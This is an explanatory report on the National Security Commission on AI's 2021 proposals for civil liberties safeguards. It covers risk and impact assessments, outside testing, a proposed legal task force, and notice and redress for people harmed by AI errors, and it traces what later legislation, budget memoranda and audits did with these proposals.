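# The National Security Commission on AI's proposals for civil liberties safeguards (2021)

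## The commission's approach, and its decision to leave legal limits to a task force

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US President and Congress on AI. Congress created it in 2018, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the country should develop AI to meet its security and defense needs. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress wanted advice on ethical concerns, the risks of military use, competitiveness, research investment, the workforce and data sharing.

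Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members, and large technology companies were well represented. VentureBeat, covering the final vote on 1 March 2021, listed Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud.

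The report the commissioners approved is more than 750 pages long, and its main subject is competition with China. They wanted the government to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and warned that China could end the US lead in military technology within a decade. Chapter 8, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, is the last chapter of the report's first part, on defense. It fills seven pages of the January 2021 draft. A companion text, the Blueprint for Action, lists the steps for carrying out the chapter and who should take them.

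The chapter connects to the China theme partly through contrast. Schmidt told a House hearing on 12 March 2021 that "in the face of digital authoritarianism" the country had to offer a democratic model of using AI for security, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021). The connection is also practical. In NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the official web summary of the final chapter, the commissioners insisted that intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement agencies must keep the ability to build and use AI, and argued that public trust depends on "justified assurance" that they respect people's rights. The commissioners therefore assumed that agencies would use these tools and considered the terms on which they should do so.

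The chapter uses several legal terms. Privacy is a person's control over information about them and their freedom from intrusive observation. Civil liberties are freedoms that the government must respect, such as speech, assembly and freedom from unreasonable searches. Civil rights are rights to equal treatment regardless of race, religion or sex. Much of the chapter concerns the "U.S. person", broadly a citizen or lawful permanent resident, because existing intelligence rules mainly protect that group. Many of the tools it discusses run on national security systems, a legal category of government computer systems used for intelligence, military and related work. Ordinary federal rules often exempt these systems, so a safeguard written for the whole government may not cover them.

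### The diagnosis

The commissioners' first worry was aggregation. A phone's location history, a browsing history and a list of card payments may each reveal little, but software that joins them can produce what lawyers call a "mosaic", a picture of someone's movements, habits and associations that no single source contains. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which contains the full chapter as drafted that January, says that combining data this way is useful for finding threats but also raises doubts about how far a border or police search may go.

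Private companies hold much of the data, which can weaken its protection under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on government searches. The amendment protects information in which a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and courts have often held that people give up some of that expectation when they hand information to a third party. Agencies can also buy data from brokers. The commissioners thought Congress and the courts would have to decide whether the existing constraints were adequate, and did not answer the question themselves.

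The commissioners then described problems with the technology itself. If nobody can trace how a system reached a recommendation, an official will struggle to justify acting on it, which is a serious problem when the action is an arrest or a search of Americans' communications. Models can also change with new data or through interaction with other models, so a system that passed its tests may later behave differently. The commissioners added that bias can enter at many stages of development, citing tests of facial recognition by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Some systems in those tests were up to 100 times more likely to return a false match for a non-white person than for a white one, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020). EPIC, a privacy group, submitted the comments to the commission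 and became its most persistent critic.

Alongside its concerns about AI, the draft suggests that machine analysis might be more precise than human analysis and that AI could help overseers watch agencies in real time.

### Principles and recommendations

The commissioners set out separate principles for three settings rather than one rule for every agency, because the legal authority to spy abroad is quite different from the authority to police at home.

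For foreign intelligence, the commission welcomed the AI ethics guidance of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. It asked for close attention to the rules on how much of Americans' data agencies may keep, for how long, and when analysts may search it. It wrote that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must ensure that automated screening at the border leads agents only to information they need and may lawfully see, and does not impermissibly single people out by race or religion. The commission used its strongest language about domestic policing, where it thought facial recognition and other biometric surveillance (identification by bodily traits) "may be outpacing rules for their proper use". It called for "special caution" there and said the principles at risk were equal protection, due process, limits on searches, and freedom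 of speech and assembly.

These are instructions to be careful, and an agency could follow them while using almost any tool. The recommendations are more concrete:

- Agencies should invest in AI tools that help auditors and overseers protect privacy and civil liberties.
- Congress should require risk and impact assessments for new AI systems, and for major updates, that involve U.S. persons.
- Agencies should test systems for privacy and fairness before and during use, and outside centers should test some of them independently.
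- DHS and the FBI should check that people whom an AI error harms can contest the result, and the Attorney General should issue guidance on due process.
- The government should strengthen its overseers, among them the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, and should set up a task force on the law.

### A task force in place of limits

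None of these proposals would forbid an agency to use AI for a particular purpose. The commissioners deliberately omitted such bans, writing that they would not try "to draw all of the lines" between acceptable and unacceptable uses. That sentence is the same in the draft and the final version.

The commission left legal limits on surveillance and policing to a task force, though it took definite positions on other issues in the report. It wanted the United States to affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

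The proposed task force would look for gaps in policy and law, both for AI already in use and for newer technologies, and recommend legislative and regulatory reforms. It would also recommend institutional changes so that the effects on rights would continue to be assessed after it disbanded. A footnote in the draft gives examples of possible reforms, including baseline standards for biometric identification, rules for government purchases of commercial AI products, and federal data privacy standards. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* reported that in the final version the task force would also advise on when agencies should publish their risk and privacy assessments. *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, confirms that either the President or Congress could have created the task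 force.

A limit would therefore become binding only after someone appointed the task force, its members agreed on recommendations, and Congress or a regulator adopted them.

### The argument over binding limits

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, had objected to this approach before the draft existed. In its September 2020 comments, it asked the commission to propose a statute with baseline rules for every federal agency. One available model was the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a set of twelve principles from 2018. They include a right to know the basis of an AI decision about oneself, and bans on secret profiling systems and general-purpose scores for citizens or residents.

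EPIC's best evidence came from the commission's own reports. The first two quarterly reports in 2020 contained dozens of legislative proposals and 65 pages of draft statutory text, on subjects such as a digital service academy and tax credits for AI development. On responsible use, EPIC counted five modest recommendations for Congress, one of which was to ask agency leaders critical questions. Given this contrast, the commission does not seem to have been reluctant in general to tell Congress what to enact.

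Two commissioners had explained their reasoning at a meeting on 20 July 2020. Horvitz said they were "still learning a lot" about how to apply principles such as fairness, and that asking Congress to legislate on a single set of ethical principles would be "challenging". Mignon Clyburn, a former acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that a statute is "but a snapshot in time" and that other, more nimble bodies should share the work.

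EPIC answered that Congress could set minimum requirements by statute, agencies could work out the details through public rulemaking, and both could revise their rules later. This addresses Clyburn's point fairly well, but Horvitz's less well, because a legislator who writes "fairness" into law has to choose among competing definitions of it. However, some of EPIC's proposals, like the ban on secret profiling, did not require a definition of fairness.

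The public could hear Horvitz and Clyburn that day because EPIC had gone to court. According to EPIC's case archive, the commission did its early work behind closed doors, in more than 200 meetings with technology firms, defense contractors and others, and did not respond adequately to requests for its records. EPIC sued in September 2019. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission was an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act and had to disclose records. On 1 June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied too, and ordered the commission to open its meetings. The first public meeting followed seven weeks later. The parties settled the remaining claim, over EPIC's legal fees, in July 2021. In the preface to its final report, the commission describes itself as committed to transparency and correctly counts five public sessions and more than 2,500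 released pages, though a good part of that openness resulted from a court order.

EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) welcomed the final report's assessments and stronger oversight board. EPIC also repeated its warning that, without express limits, "the technology will quickly outpace our collective ability to regulate it". John Davisson, its senior counsel, told Nextgov that recommending legal limits had been part of the commission's mandate, and that its members were "taking it down to the next advisory body". He thought a commission with so many industry representatives should have had more people from civil society and human rights groups.

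Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said in a statement published by VentureBeat that the government should establish civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deploy AI systems widely, not "after dangerous systems have already become entrenched". His argument is persuasive because a task force takes time, and a system in daily use acquires budgets, contracts and users who will resist its removal.

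The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), which advises governments on AI, had raised similar points in a letter on the draft that February. It complained that the commissioners had "put over for future work by others" the updating of US law. It was also disappointed that they described China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but did not propose any ban on face surveillance in the US, although a bill for a federal moratorium was already before Congress. Marc Rotenberg, who signed the letter, had led EPIC until 2020, so the two groups' criticisms are not independent.

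*Caution ahead*, a May 2021 article in The Hill by NSCAI commissioners with Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc of the PCLOB, made the fullest case for a task force. It warned that agencies could buy location histories from phone apps, or collections of face images scraped from the web, without a warrant and feed them into AI systems. It said the law on such purchases was full of "gaps and gray areas" and that someone needed to map it first.

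The commission also argued that existing oversight was too narrow. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was the only independent executive agency created specifically to protect privacy and civil liberties, but it could review only efforts against terrorism, and government use of AI would spread far beyond that. A time-limited task force, with members from civil society, industry, academia and government, could examine all of the government's uses of AI and work out how to set up independent oversight of them.

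This is a good argument for having a task force, but a weaker one for proposing no legal limits in the meantime. The commission could have recommended a few limits within national security, its own field, and left the wider survey to others. Still, it had no power to bind anyone, and any ban it proposed would also have needed Congress to enact it.

### What became of the proposal

Senators Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and Ben Sasse, a Republican, took up the idea in an amendment, apparently drafted in 2021, titled *Task Force on Organizational Structure for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Oversight*. It would have given the President 90 days to appoint a task force on the privacy, civil rights and civil liberties implications of AI. The task force was evidently never created, because Bennet tried again on 27 April 2023 with a bill for the same purpose, the U.S. Senate's *ASSESS AI Act*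 (2023).

The bill closely follows the commission's design. The task force would find gaps in law and policy and recommend reforms. These would include baseline standards for biometric identification, including recognition by gait or typing, for data in federal custody, and for AI that agencies buy. Its members would include the chair of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the privacy and civil liberties officers of ten departments and offices, and six to ten people from outside government. It would deliver an interim report within a year and a final one at 18 months, then dissolve.

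Bennet also went further than the commission in places. His task force would consider whether the government needed a new organization to oversee its use of AI, and how broad any national security exemption should be. When he introduced the bill, he said the government "should lead by example". The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Introduces Legislation to Stand Up An AI Task Force* (2023), published two years after the commission reported, criticized the government for still lacking a comprehensive roadmap for its AI policies.

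The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day Bennet introduced it, and CongressDocket's *ASSESS AI Act* page shows no later action. The *ASSESS AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct. No task force of the kind the commission described appears to have been created.

House leaders launched a similarly named body, a bipartisan task force on AI, in February 2024, and its 24 members reported that December, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). They discussed privacy and civil rights among many other subjects. But the members were legislators planning Congress's work on AI in general, and the group did not include the agency privacy officers and outside experts whom the commission's supporters had in mind.

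Congress did follow up on the final report in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the act required the Defense Department to state whether it would implement each of the commission's recommendations and to justify any refusal. That requirement could do little for the task force proposal, since only the President or Congress could set up the task force.

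Rules for federal AI came from the White House instead, and they proved easy to undo. President Biden's October 2023 order placed more than 100 requirements on agencies. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the White House budget office then issued two new memoranda on using and buying AI. The order's reversal after 15 months gives some support to EPIC's view that baseline rules belong in a statute.

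It is less certain whether Congress had enacted any limit on AI surveillance of Americans by late 2026. Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me*, an essay on AI and democracy, describes a local policing program that ended after a 2024 lawsuit and warns that similar technologies are spreading "in the absence of clear federal constraints or guidelines". Because the remark is about policing, it is only partial evidence on federal intelligence work. It also does not rule out a narrower or more recent law.

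## Assessing and testing AI systems before and during use

The commissioners proposed no banned uses, so much of the protection in Chapter 8 depends on agencies finding out how a system affects people before they rely on it. For example, if DHS wanted software that combines travel records, visa files and purchased data to flag some arriving passengers for a second inspection, the proposed safeguards would apply because some of those passengers would be citizens or permanent residents.

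### One system's path through the process

The first step comes while engineers are still building the tool. In the January 2021 draft, NSCAI asked the intelligence agencies, DHS and the FBI to assess the risks to the privacy, civil liberties and civil rights of U.S. persons, to take measures against them, and to document the risks they accepted. For example, an official who decides that a certain rate of false flags is tolerable would have to record that decision where an auditor could later read it.

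For assessment methods, the commissioners pointed agencies to their own practice guide, first published in July 2020. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes its practices as "a floor, rather than a ceiling" and applies them from early design through testing to maintenance. As an example of what a risk assessment should catch, it cites a program hospitals used to recommend which patients should get additional care, which affected Black patients much worse than white ones across millions of cases. The Defense Department was developing a similar tool to find service members whose health might end their careers, and Horvitz and his co-authors wanted developers to look for the same fault from the start. The DHS tool could have a similar fault. If engineers train it on records of past inspections,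 it may learn whom inspectors used to stop rather than who was dangerous.

Next, an "office, committee, or team" within the agency would review the tool before deployment and check its compliance throughout its use. The draft says this office should be able to assess data, document models and test how well the results fit the intended use. It does not expressly give the office power to stop a deployment. Most agencies would have had to build this capacity almost from nothing. According to the draft's chapter on testing, only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead for responsible AI, and staff elsewhere typically did the job part-time as volunteers.

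An outside laboratory would then test the tool. Testing would be mandatory for high-stakes systems and voluntary for the rest. The commission suggested using a national laboratory, a university research center affiliated with the government, or a federally funded research and development center, which is a nonprofit that works for agencies under long-term contracts. According to a footnote, "an organization" that the commission did not name would write the criteria for when the risk to rights was high enough to require testing.

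The checks would continue after launch, since models can change in use. The draft asks agencies to state which definition of fairness they are assuming. This is sensible because a tool can have equal error rates for two groups and still flag one far more often. The draft also warns that anonymized data may not stay anonymous, since analysts could, for example, identify a phone's owner by linking location records to other data.

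### What the agency would report

The commission changed its proposed reporting duty between January and March 2021. The draft called on Congress to require DHS and the FBI to publish a civil rights and civil liberties report for each new AI system or "significant system refresh" (a major update). The intelligence agencies would have to assess risks but not publish these reports.

The final version would require more agencies to produce AI Risk Assessment Reports and AI Impact Assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the intelligence community alongside the FBI and DHS among the agencies covered. But according to *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections*, the requirement now applies to a new "qualifying" system, or a significant refresh, that involves U.S. persons. It may therefore cover fewer systems than before, depending on who decides what qualifies.

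*Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022), citing the Blueprint for Action, explains that agencies would identify risks at the outset in a risk assessment and evaluate impacts after deployment in an impact assessment, in order to measure and reduce the risks they had identified. For the screening tool, an agency might predict in the risk assessment that travelers with common names would face more false flags, then count in the impact assessment how many did. The main chapter seems to have kept the draft's simpler wording, so people who read only that chapter would probably have missed the plan for assessments both before and after deployment. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* describes only "civil rights and civil liberty reports" for new or updated systems.

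The commissioners also said the President should require the reports if Congress did not. They accepted that secrecy is sometimes essential for intelligence and police work, so "public transparency" did not mean publishing everything.

The commission also wanted changes to two older documents. One was the privacy impact assessment, which Congress created in the E-Government Act of 2002. Before an agency builds or buys a computer system that handles information about identifiable people, it must state what information it will collect, why, who it will share it with and how it will protect it. It must publish the assessment where practicable. The act does not require these assessments for national security systems.

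The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a system-of-records notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, if it keeps files it can search by a person's name or number. The notice states what kinds of people and records the files cover and how the agency may share them.

Congress designed neither document with AI in mind. DHS could accurately describe every database behind its screening tool without mentioning how often the tool is wrong. The draft asks DHS and the FBI to improve both documents so that they give "a more holistic view of the role of AI systems" before use. This would have been a modest change that the agencies could mostly have made themselves. The Privacy Act itself had still not been reformed five years later. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, offers a bipartisan plan to modernize it, prompted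 by political appointees' access to Americans' personal data in 2025 and then by immigration enforcement.

John Davisson of EPIC, who was otherwise critical of the report, told Nextgov that mandatory AI risk assessments were among its most important reforms. He compared them to privacy impact assessments, whose standards he also supported updating because agencies' compliance was "wildly divergent".

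Agencies have not always complied with existing privacy requirements. The commission's draft cites a 2020 GAO finding that Customs and Border Protection's privacy notices about facial recognition at airports were not always current or available. In 2023 the DHS inspector general reported that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had bought and used phone location data without first completing privacy impact assessments, which had been required for two decades. It is hard to be confident that agencies would do better with a new, more technical assessment unless someone outside the program could make them.

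### Agencies that grade themselves

Under the commission's plan, the agency that wants a system also assesses it. In a paper commissioned by the digital rights group Access Now, Nonnecke and Dawson warn that in risk-based schemes generally, a system wrongly labeled low-risk escapes oversight, and a developer who sets the label has a reason to understate the risk. They also warn that assessments could become "smokescreens" for abuses. The word "qualifying" in the final report leaves room for agencies to understate risk in the same way. DHS could argue that its screening tool matters little because it only suggests whom to inspect and an officer makes the decision.

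Secrecy makes the problem worse because an intelligence agency can classify a weak assessment, leaving only cleared officials, inspectors general and congressional committees able to find flaws that critics would probably point out if a company had published it. A classified assessment still has some value, because it leaves a record and forces somebody to think about the risk. But it does little for public trust, which was the commission's main reason for wanting these reports.

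Outside testing would address part of this. A laboratory that did not build the tool has less reason to overstate its performance, and can measure error rates with data the developers have not seen. EPIC counted "an independent auditor for AI systems" among the report's key safeguards. That description may be too generous to the testing centers, which the draft justifies chiefly as extra expertise for agencies that lack it. The suggested laboratories also depend on government money, sometimes from the agencies whose systems they would test. And while a laboratory can report that a tool wrongly flags, say, 2 percent of travelers, the agency would still decide whether that rate is acceptable and whether it may lawfully use the data.

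The threshold is the more serious gap. If agencies could influence which systems counted as high-stakes, they could avoid both the report and the mandatory test. An outside body with access to the full list of systems could have closed that gap, and the draft's unnamed "organization" might have become such a body.

### From the proposals to federal rules

Congress does not appear to have enacted the commission's reporting requirement. The question was still open there in 2023, when Senator Bennet's *ASSESS AI Act* listed "risk and impact assessment reporting" among the subjects for a proposed task force to study. Presidents acted instead, as the commissioners had suggested, with one statute playing a smaller part.

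| Instrument | Does it require assessments? | Whom does it exempt? | Waivers | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | Not for individual systems; it requires guidance, DHS policies and inventories | Intelligence community | Not applicable | Yes |
| Budget office memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) | Yes, for AI that affects rights or safety | Intelligence community; national security systems | Yes, by the agency's chief AI officer | No, replaced in April 2025 |
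| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Yes, for "high-impact" AI | Intelligence community; national security systems; some pilot projects | Yes, by the agency's chief AI officer | Apparently |
| National security memorandum and framework (October 2024) | Yes, for high-impact AI in national security systems | AI outside national security systems | Yes, by the agency's chief AI officer | Unclear |

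The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2023, comes closest to enacting the commission's work on assessment. It required the White House budget office, which sets management rules for federal agencies, to consider the commission's *Key Considerations* when writing guidance on AI. It also required DHS to adopt policies for buying and using AI that give full consideration to the effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and it required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The act cites the commission's document by name, but requiring the budget office only to "consider" it is a weak mandate. The act also exempts the intelligence community, one of the three groups the commission had wanted to cover.

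The budget office went much further in M-24-10. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by an office not directly involved in its development, and monitor it afterward. (The memorandum also required agencies to provide notice and a way to appeal.) An agency that could not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

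This is close to the first two stages of the commission's process, and it carries a penalty. The DHS screening tool would probably have fallen under M-24-10 unless DHS ran it as part of a national security system. But M-24-10 does not include the outside laboratory, so the "independent" reviewer could be another office in the same agency.

The new administration was hostile to the policy behind M-24-10. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, as posted by the national security think tank CNAS (2025), says Biden's AI order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It is a little surprising that M-25-21 kept so much of M-24-10. Agencies still have to test high-impact AI before deployment, write an impact assessment that covers privacy and civil rights, have someone outside the development team review it, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The last requirement is almost exactly what the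 commission had asked for. The budget office dropped the separate duty to assess whether a system treats groups unequally, and allowed agencies to run limited pilots without the full set of practices.

The memo that replaced M-24-10 also set a new deadline, giving agencies a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place. The deadline in M-24-10 had passed only four months before the replacement, so no general deadline for assessing these systems was in effect for most of the period between the commission's report and the spring of 2026.

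Both memoranda largely fail to solve the problem of self-classification that Nonnecke and Dawson identified. The budget office did list uses that it presumes to be covered, including many in law enforcement and immigration, which is better than leaving "qualifying" systems undefined. But an agency can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition in its case, and the definition depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Police agencies often describe a facial recognition match as only an investigative lead, and an agency that wanted to avoid the rules could use that description to argue that the match is not a principal basis for its decisions.

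Neither memorandum requires agencies to publish the assessments in full. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for sensitive ones. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, recommended in 2024 that the government narrow the exception for "sensitive law enforcement" uses. Its document archive, NAIAC (2025), contains its work on the subject. Without a narrower exception, the inventories may omit some of the systems that worried the commission most.

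National security systems needed separate rules. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security (White House, 2024), and an accompanying framework required agencies to assess and test high-impact AI in these systems. High-impact AI included AI that serves as a principal basis for classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist. As in the civilian rules, an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers. The framework also banned a few uses outright, which the commission had declined to do.

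The framework was the only one of the four instruments that required assessments of the intelligence community's high-impact systems. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to review the policies that had come out of Biden's AI order, including the memorandum. It is unclear whether the framework was still in force in December 2026. If it was not, the intelligence agencies would be left mainly with their own ethics guidance and internal directives.

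The memorandum also gave the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, a role in testing commercial models before release. This role only partly resembles that of the commission's testing centers, since the institute was to look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons in models that companies volunteered. NIST's long-running facial recognition tests come closer, but they measure algorithms that vendors submit, not the whole process by which an airport agent acts on a match.

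### What auditors found

Auditors have mostly examined whether agencies set up processes for assessing AI, and have usually found that they had partly done so. In December 2023 GAO reviewed 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Fifteen of the 20 had inventories with missing or inaccurate information. This is a more basic failure than a poor assessment, because an agency cannot assess a system it has not listed.

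In February 2024, GAO reported that DHS's inventory listed two AI uses for cybersecurity, one of which turned out not to be AI. GAO checked the other, a tool that detects personal information in cyber threat data, against 11 practices from GAO's own accountability framework. DHS had fully carried out four. It had not documented where the tool's development data came from or assessed how reliable that data was, though a risk assessment should establish both early on.

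A December 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general examined only how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) were integrating AI in their roles as members of the intelligence community. The FBI had created an AI Ethics Council to review proposed uses, much like the office the commission had recommended, but the council had a growing backlog. The auditors also reported that vendors do not always tell buyers when they add AI to commercial products. The commission's process does not handle this problem well, because an agency cannot review AI it does not know about. The DEA used only one AI tool in its intelligence work, which it had obtained from another agency.

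In a January 2025 audit, the DHS inspector general credited the department with issuing guidance, appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups. But the inspector general also found that the department's records of its AI uses were unreliable and that it had not done enough to ensure those uses complied with privacy and civil rights requirements. The inspector general made 20 recommendations.

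All four audits predate M-25-21, so they cannot show whether agencies met the April 2026 deadline. The auditors also did not measure how often an assessment led an agency to change or abandon a system, which is the outcome that matters most for the commission's idea. The FBI's backlog suggests that a review office needs enough staff to keep pace with the systems it reviews, because otherwise an agency will face pressure either to wait for months or to go ahead without the review.

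## Notice, appeal and due process when an AI system is wrong

Assessment and testing can lower a system's error rate but cannot bring it to zero. NSCAI acknowledged in its final report that agencies that deploy any AI system have to accept "non-zero false positive and false negative rates." A false positive is when the system flags someone it shouldn't, and a false negative is when it fails to flag someone it should.

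False positives matter even when they are rare. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 travelers and is looking for 100 of them. The system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

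The system correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent travelers, yet about 1,000 of its roughly 1,090 flags are errors because true matches are rare. An officer who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. The agency could require a higher score before the system flags anyone, but then it would probably miss more than 10 of the people it is looking for.

The invented rate of 0.1 percent is not especially pessimistic. The Washington Times (2025) reported figures on face recognition at airport checkpoints from the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. When software compares a traveler with a single identity document, it accepts a false match less than once in 100,000 times. When it searches for a face among many stored ones, the false positive rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 percent. Airports are also a favorable setting, because the lighting is good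 and people look at the camera.

Some agencies have not measured this kind of error at all. *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to senators by Faiza Patel, who directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a 2016 GAO finding that the FBI had not tested how often its face recognition system returned the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that the system produced only leads and so could not produce false positives. That reasoning is hard to accept, since the system returned up to 50 candidates per search and agents could investigate any of them.

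### What due process requires

In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI gave three examples of errors that people should be able to challenge: a refused visa, a place on the no-fly list and an arrest. It tied these examples to due process, the Fifth Amendment rule that the federal government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedures. For an AI error, the person mainly needs notice of the decision, an explanation specific enough to contest, and a decision-maker with the power to correct the mistake.

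Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, judges decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The argument for safeguards is stronger when most of a system's flags are wrong, but it is weaker for a ten-minute bag search than for a no-fly listing that can last for years.

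The explanation is the hardest part to provide when software contributed to the decision. If the traveler in the invented example had the same name as a suspect, or an old record was out of date, identity papers or a corrected record could settle the problem. If the system instead gave a high score to an unusual but lawful itinerary, the traveler could rebut the score only if someone could reconstruct which data and model version produced it.

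A person under arrest has the strongest protections of the three, because a prosecutor must eventually prove the case in court. But the commissioners noted that defendants had faced "substantial impediments" when they challenged AI predictions, and that courts had no settled standards for admitting AI evidence. The federal judiciary did not publish a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for comment until 2025.

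The commission also cited the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a false face recognition match. Williams learned about the software from a detective's remark during questioning. He sued, and in 2024, more than four years after the arrest, the city agreed to pay him and to stop making arrests based on face recognition results alone. The settlement depended on his finding out that the police had used face recognition.

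### The two recommendations

The commissioners first asked DHS and the FBI to review their own policies and check whether people harmed by AI errors or misuse could seek redress and "clearly know how to do so". The agencies would also check whether people received adequate notice that AI was involved, and whether auditors could trace how a system reached a contested recommendation.

Second, the commission asked the Attorney General to issue guidance on protecting the due process rights of U.S. persons when AI "may lead to a deprivation of life or liberty". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's account, the final report kept both recommendations from the draft. The firm also notes that the commission elsewhere favored an appeals process for people affected by AI.

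Both recommendations are modest. DHS and the FBI could have completed their reviews without new legislation, and they might have found easy improvements, such as stating in refusal letters that software had contributed to the decision. But neither recommendation would give anyone a right to sue or set a deadline for answering complaints. An agency could also leave its procedures unchanged if its review found them adequate.

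The recommendations also fit the commission's own examples poorly. The State Department issues visas, but the proposed review covered only DHS and the FBI. Most visa applicants are not U.S. persons, so the Attorney General's guidance would not have protected them either. A foreigner whom an AI system wrongly linked to terrorism would have gained little from either measure, unless the error came from DHS.

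In 2024, the US Commission on Civil Rights went further, recommending that Congress create a statutory redress mechanism for people harmed by misuse of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights*.

### What a traveler can do now

Travelers can already complain through the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). If officers repeatedly delay a traveler or an airline refuses to board them, the traveler can file an inquiry with identity documents. DHS consults the agencies that hold the relevant records and sends a letter when it has finished. Travelers who are repeatedly mistaken for someone else can receive a redress number to enter when booking flights.

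This works best for mistaken identity, a common problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* describes people who reportedly could not board because their names resembled a listed person's. Just Security, discussing a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, says 40 percent of people first flagged as possible watchlist matches turn out not to match. That figure measures watchlist matching, not AI risk scores. A misidentified person can be searched or detained before anyone finds the error.

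The program is weaker when the government has identified someone correctly but is wrong to suspect them. Until 2014, DHS would not tell people whether they were on the no-fly list. A federal court in Oregon then held that the procedure violated due process, and the government revised it. U.S. persons who cannot board can now learn whether they are on the list. But, as *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) points out, the government can still withhold its reasons and evidence on national security or law enforcement grounds.

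People on other watchlists usually get no confirmation that they are listed. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, DHS generally does not tell people who use the redress process why officers gave them extra screening, so the hypothetical traveler would have almost nothing to contest. The ACLU and the Brennan Center found that Customs and Border Protection already uses machine learning to assess the risk of travelers at ports of entry.

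About a third of the 268 Americans who were on the terrorist watchlist and complained to DHS in 2022 and 2023 came off it, according to Just Security. The ACLU and Brennan Center report that 70 percent of the U.S. persons who sued over a no-fly listing were taken off the list while their cases were pending. These removals suggest that outside pressure exposes listings the government is unwilling or unable to defend. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole list, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain or sue, and some removals may reflect new information.

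Removing a name from the watchlist may not undo all the damage, because the government shares watchlist records with thousands of police agencies and about 60 foreign countries, which may already have acted on them. The ACLU and the Brennan Center also describe a possible feedback loop. Customs and Border Protection has used its screening rules to find people to nominate for the watchlist, and it may use watchlist data to develop those rules. If so, correcting a traveler's record could leave in place the pattern that led the system to flag that traveler. The groups infer this loop from public documents, and the agencies have not confirmed that they train AI on the watchlist.

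### Secrecy and the courts

A person whose complaint an agency does not resolve would normally go to court. In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Patel and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU explain why this seldom works in national security cases. People rarely receive notice, so they do not know they have something to challenge. Much of the evidence is classified, and the government uses secrecy to block review. Patel and Toomey expect opaque AI to make this worse, since a litigant may be unable to learn what data trained the system or what rules it applies.

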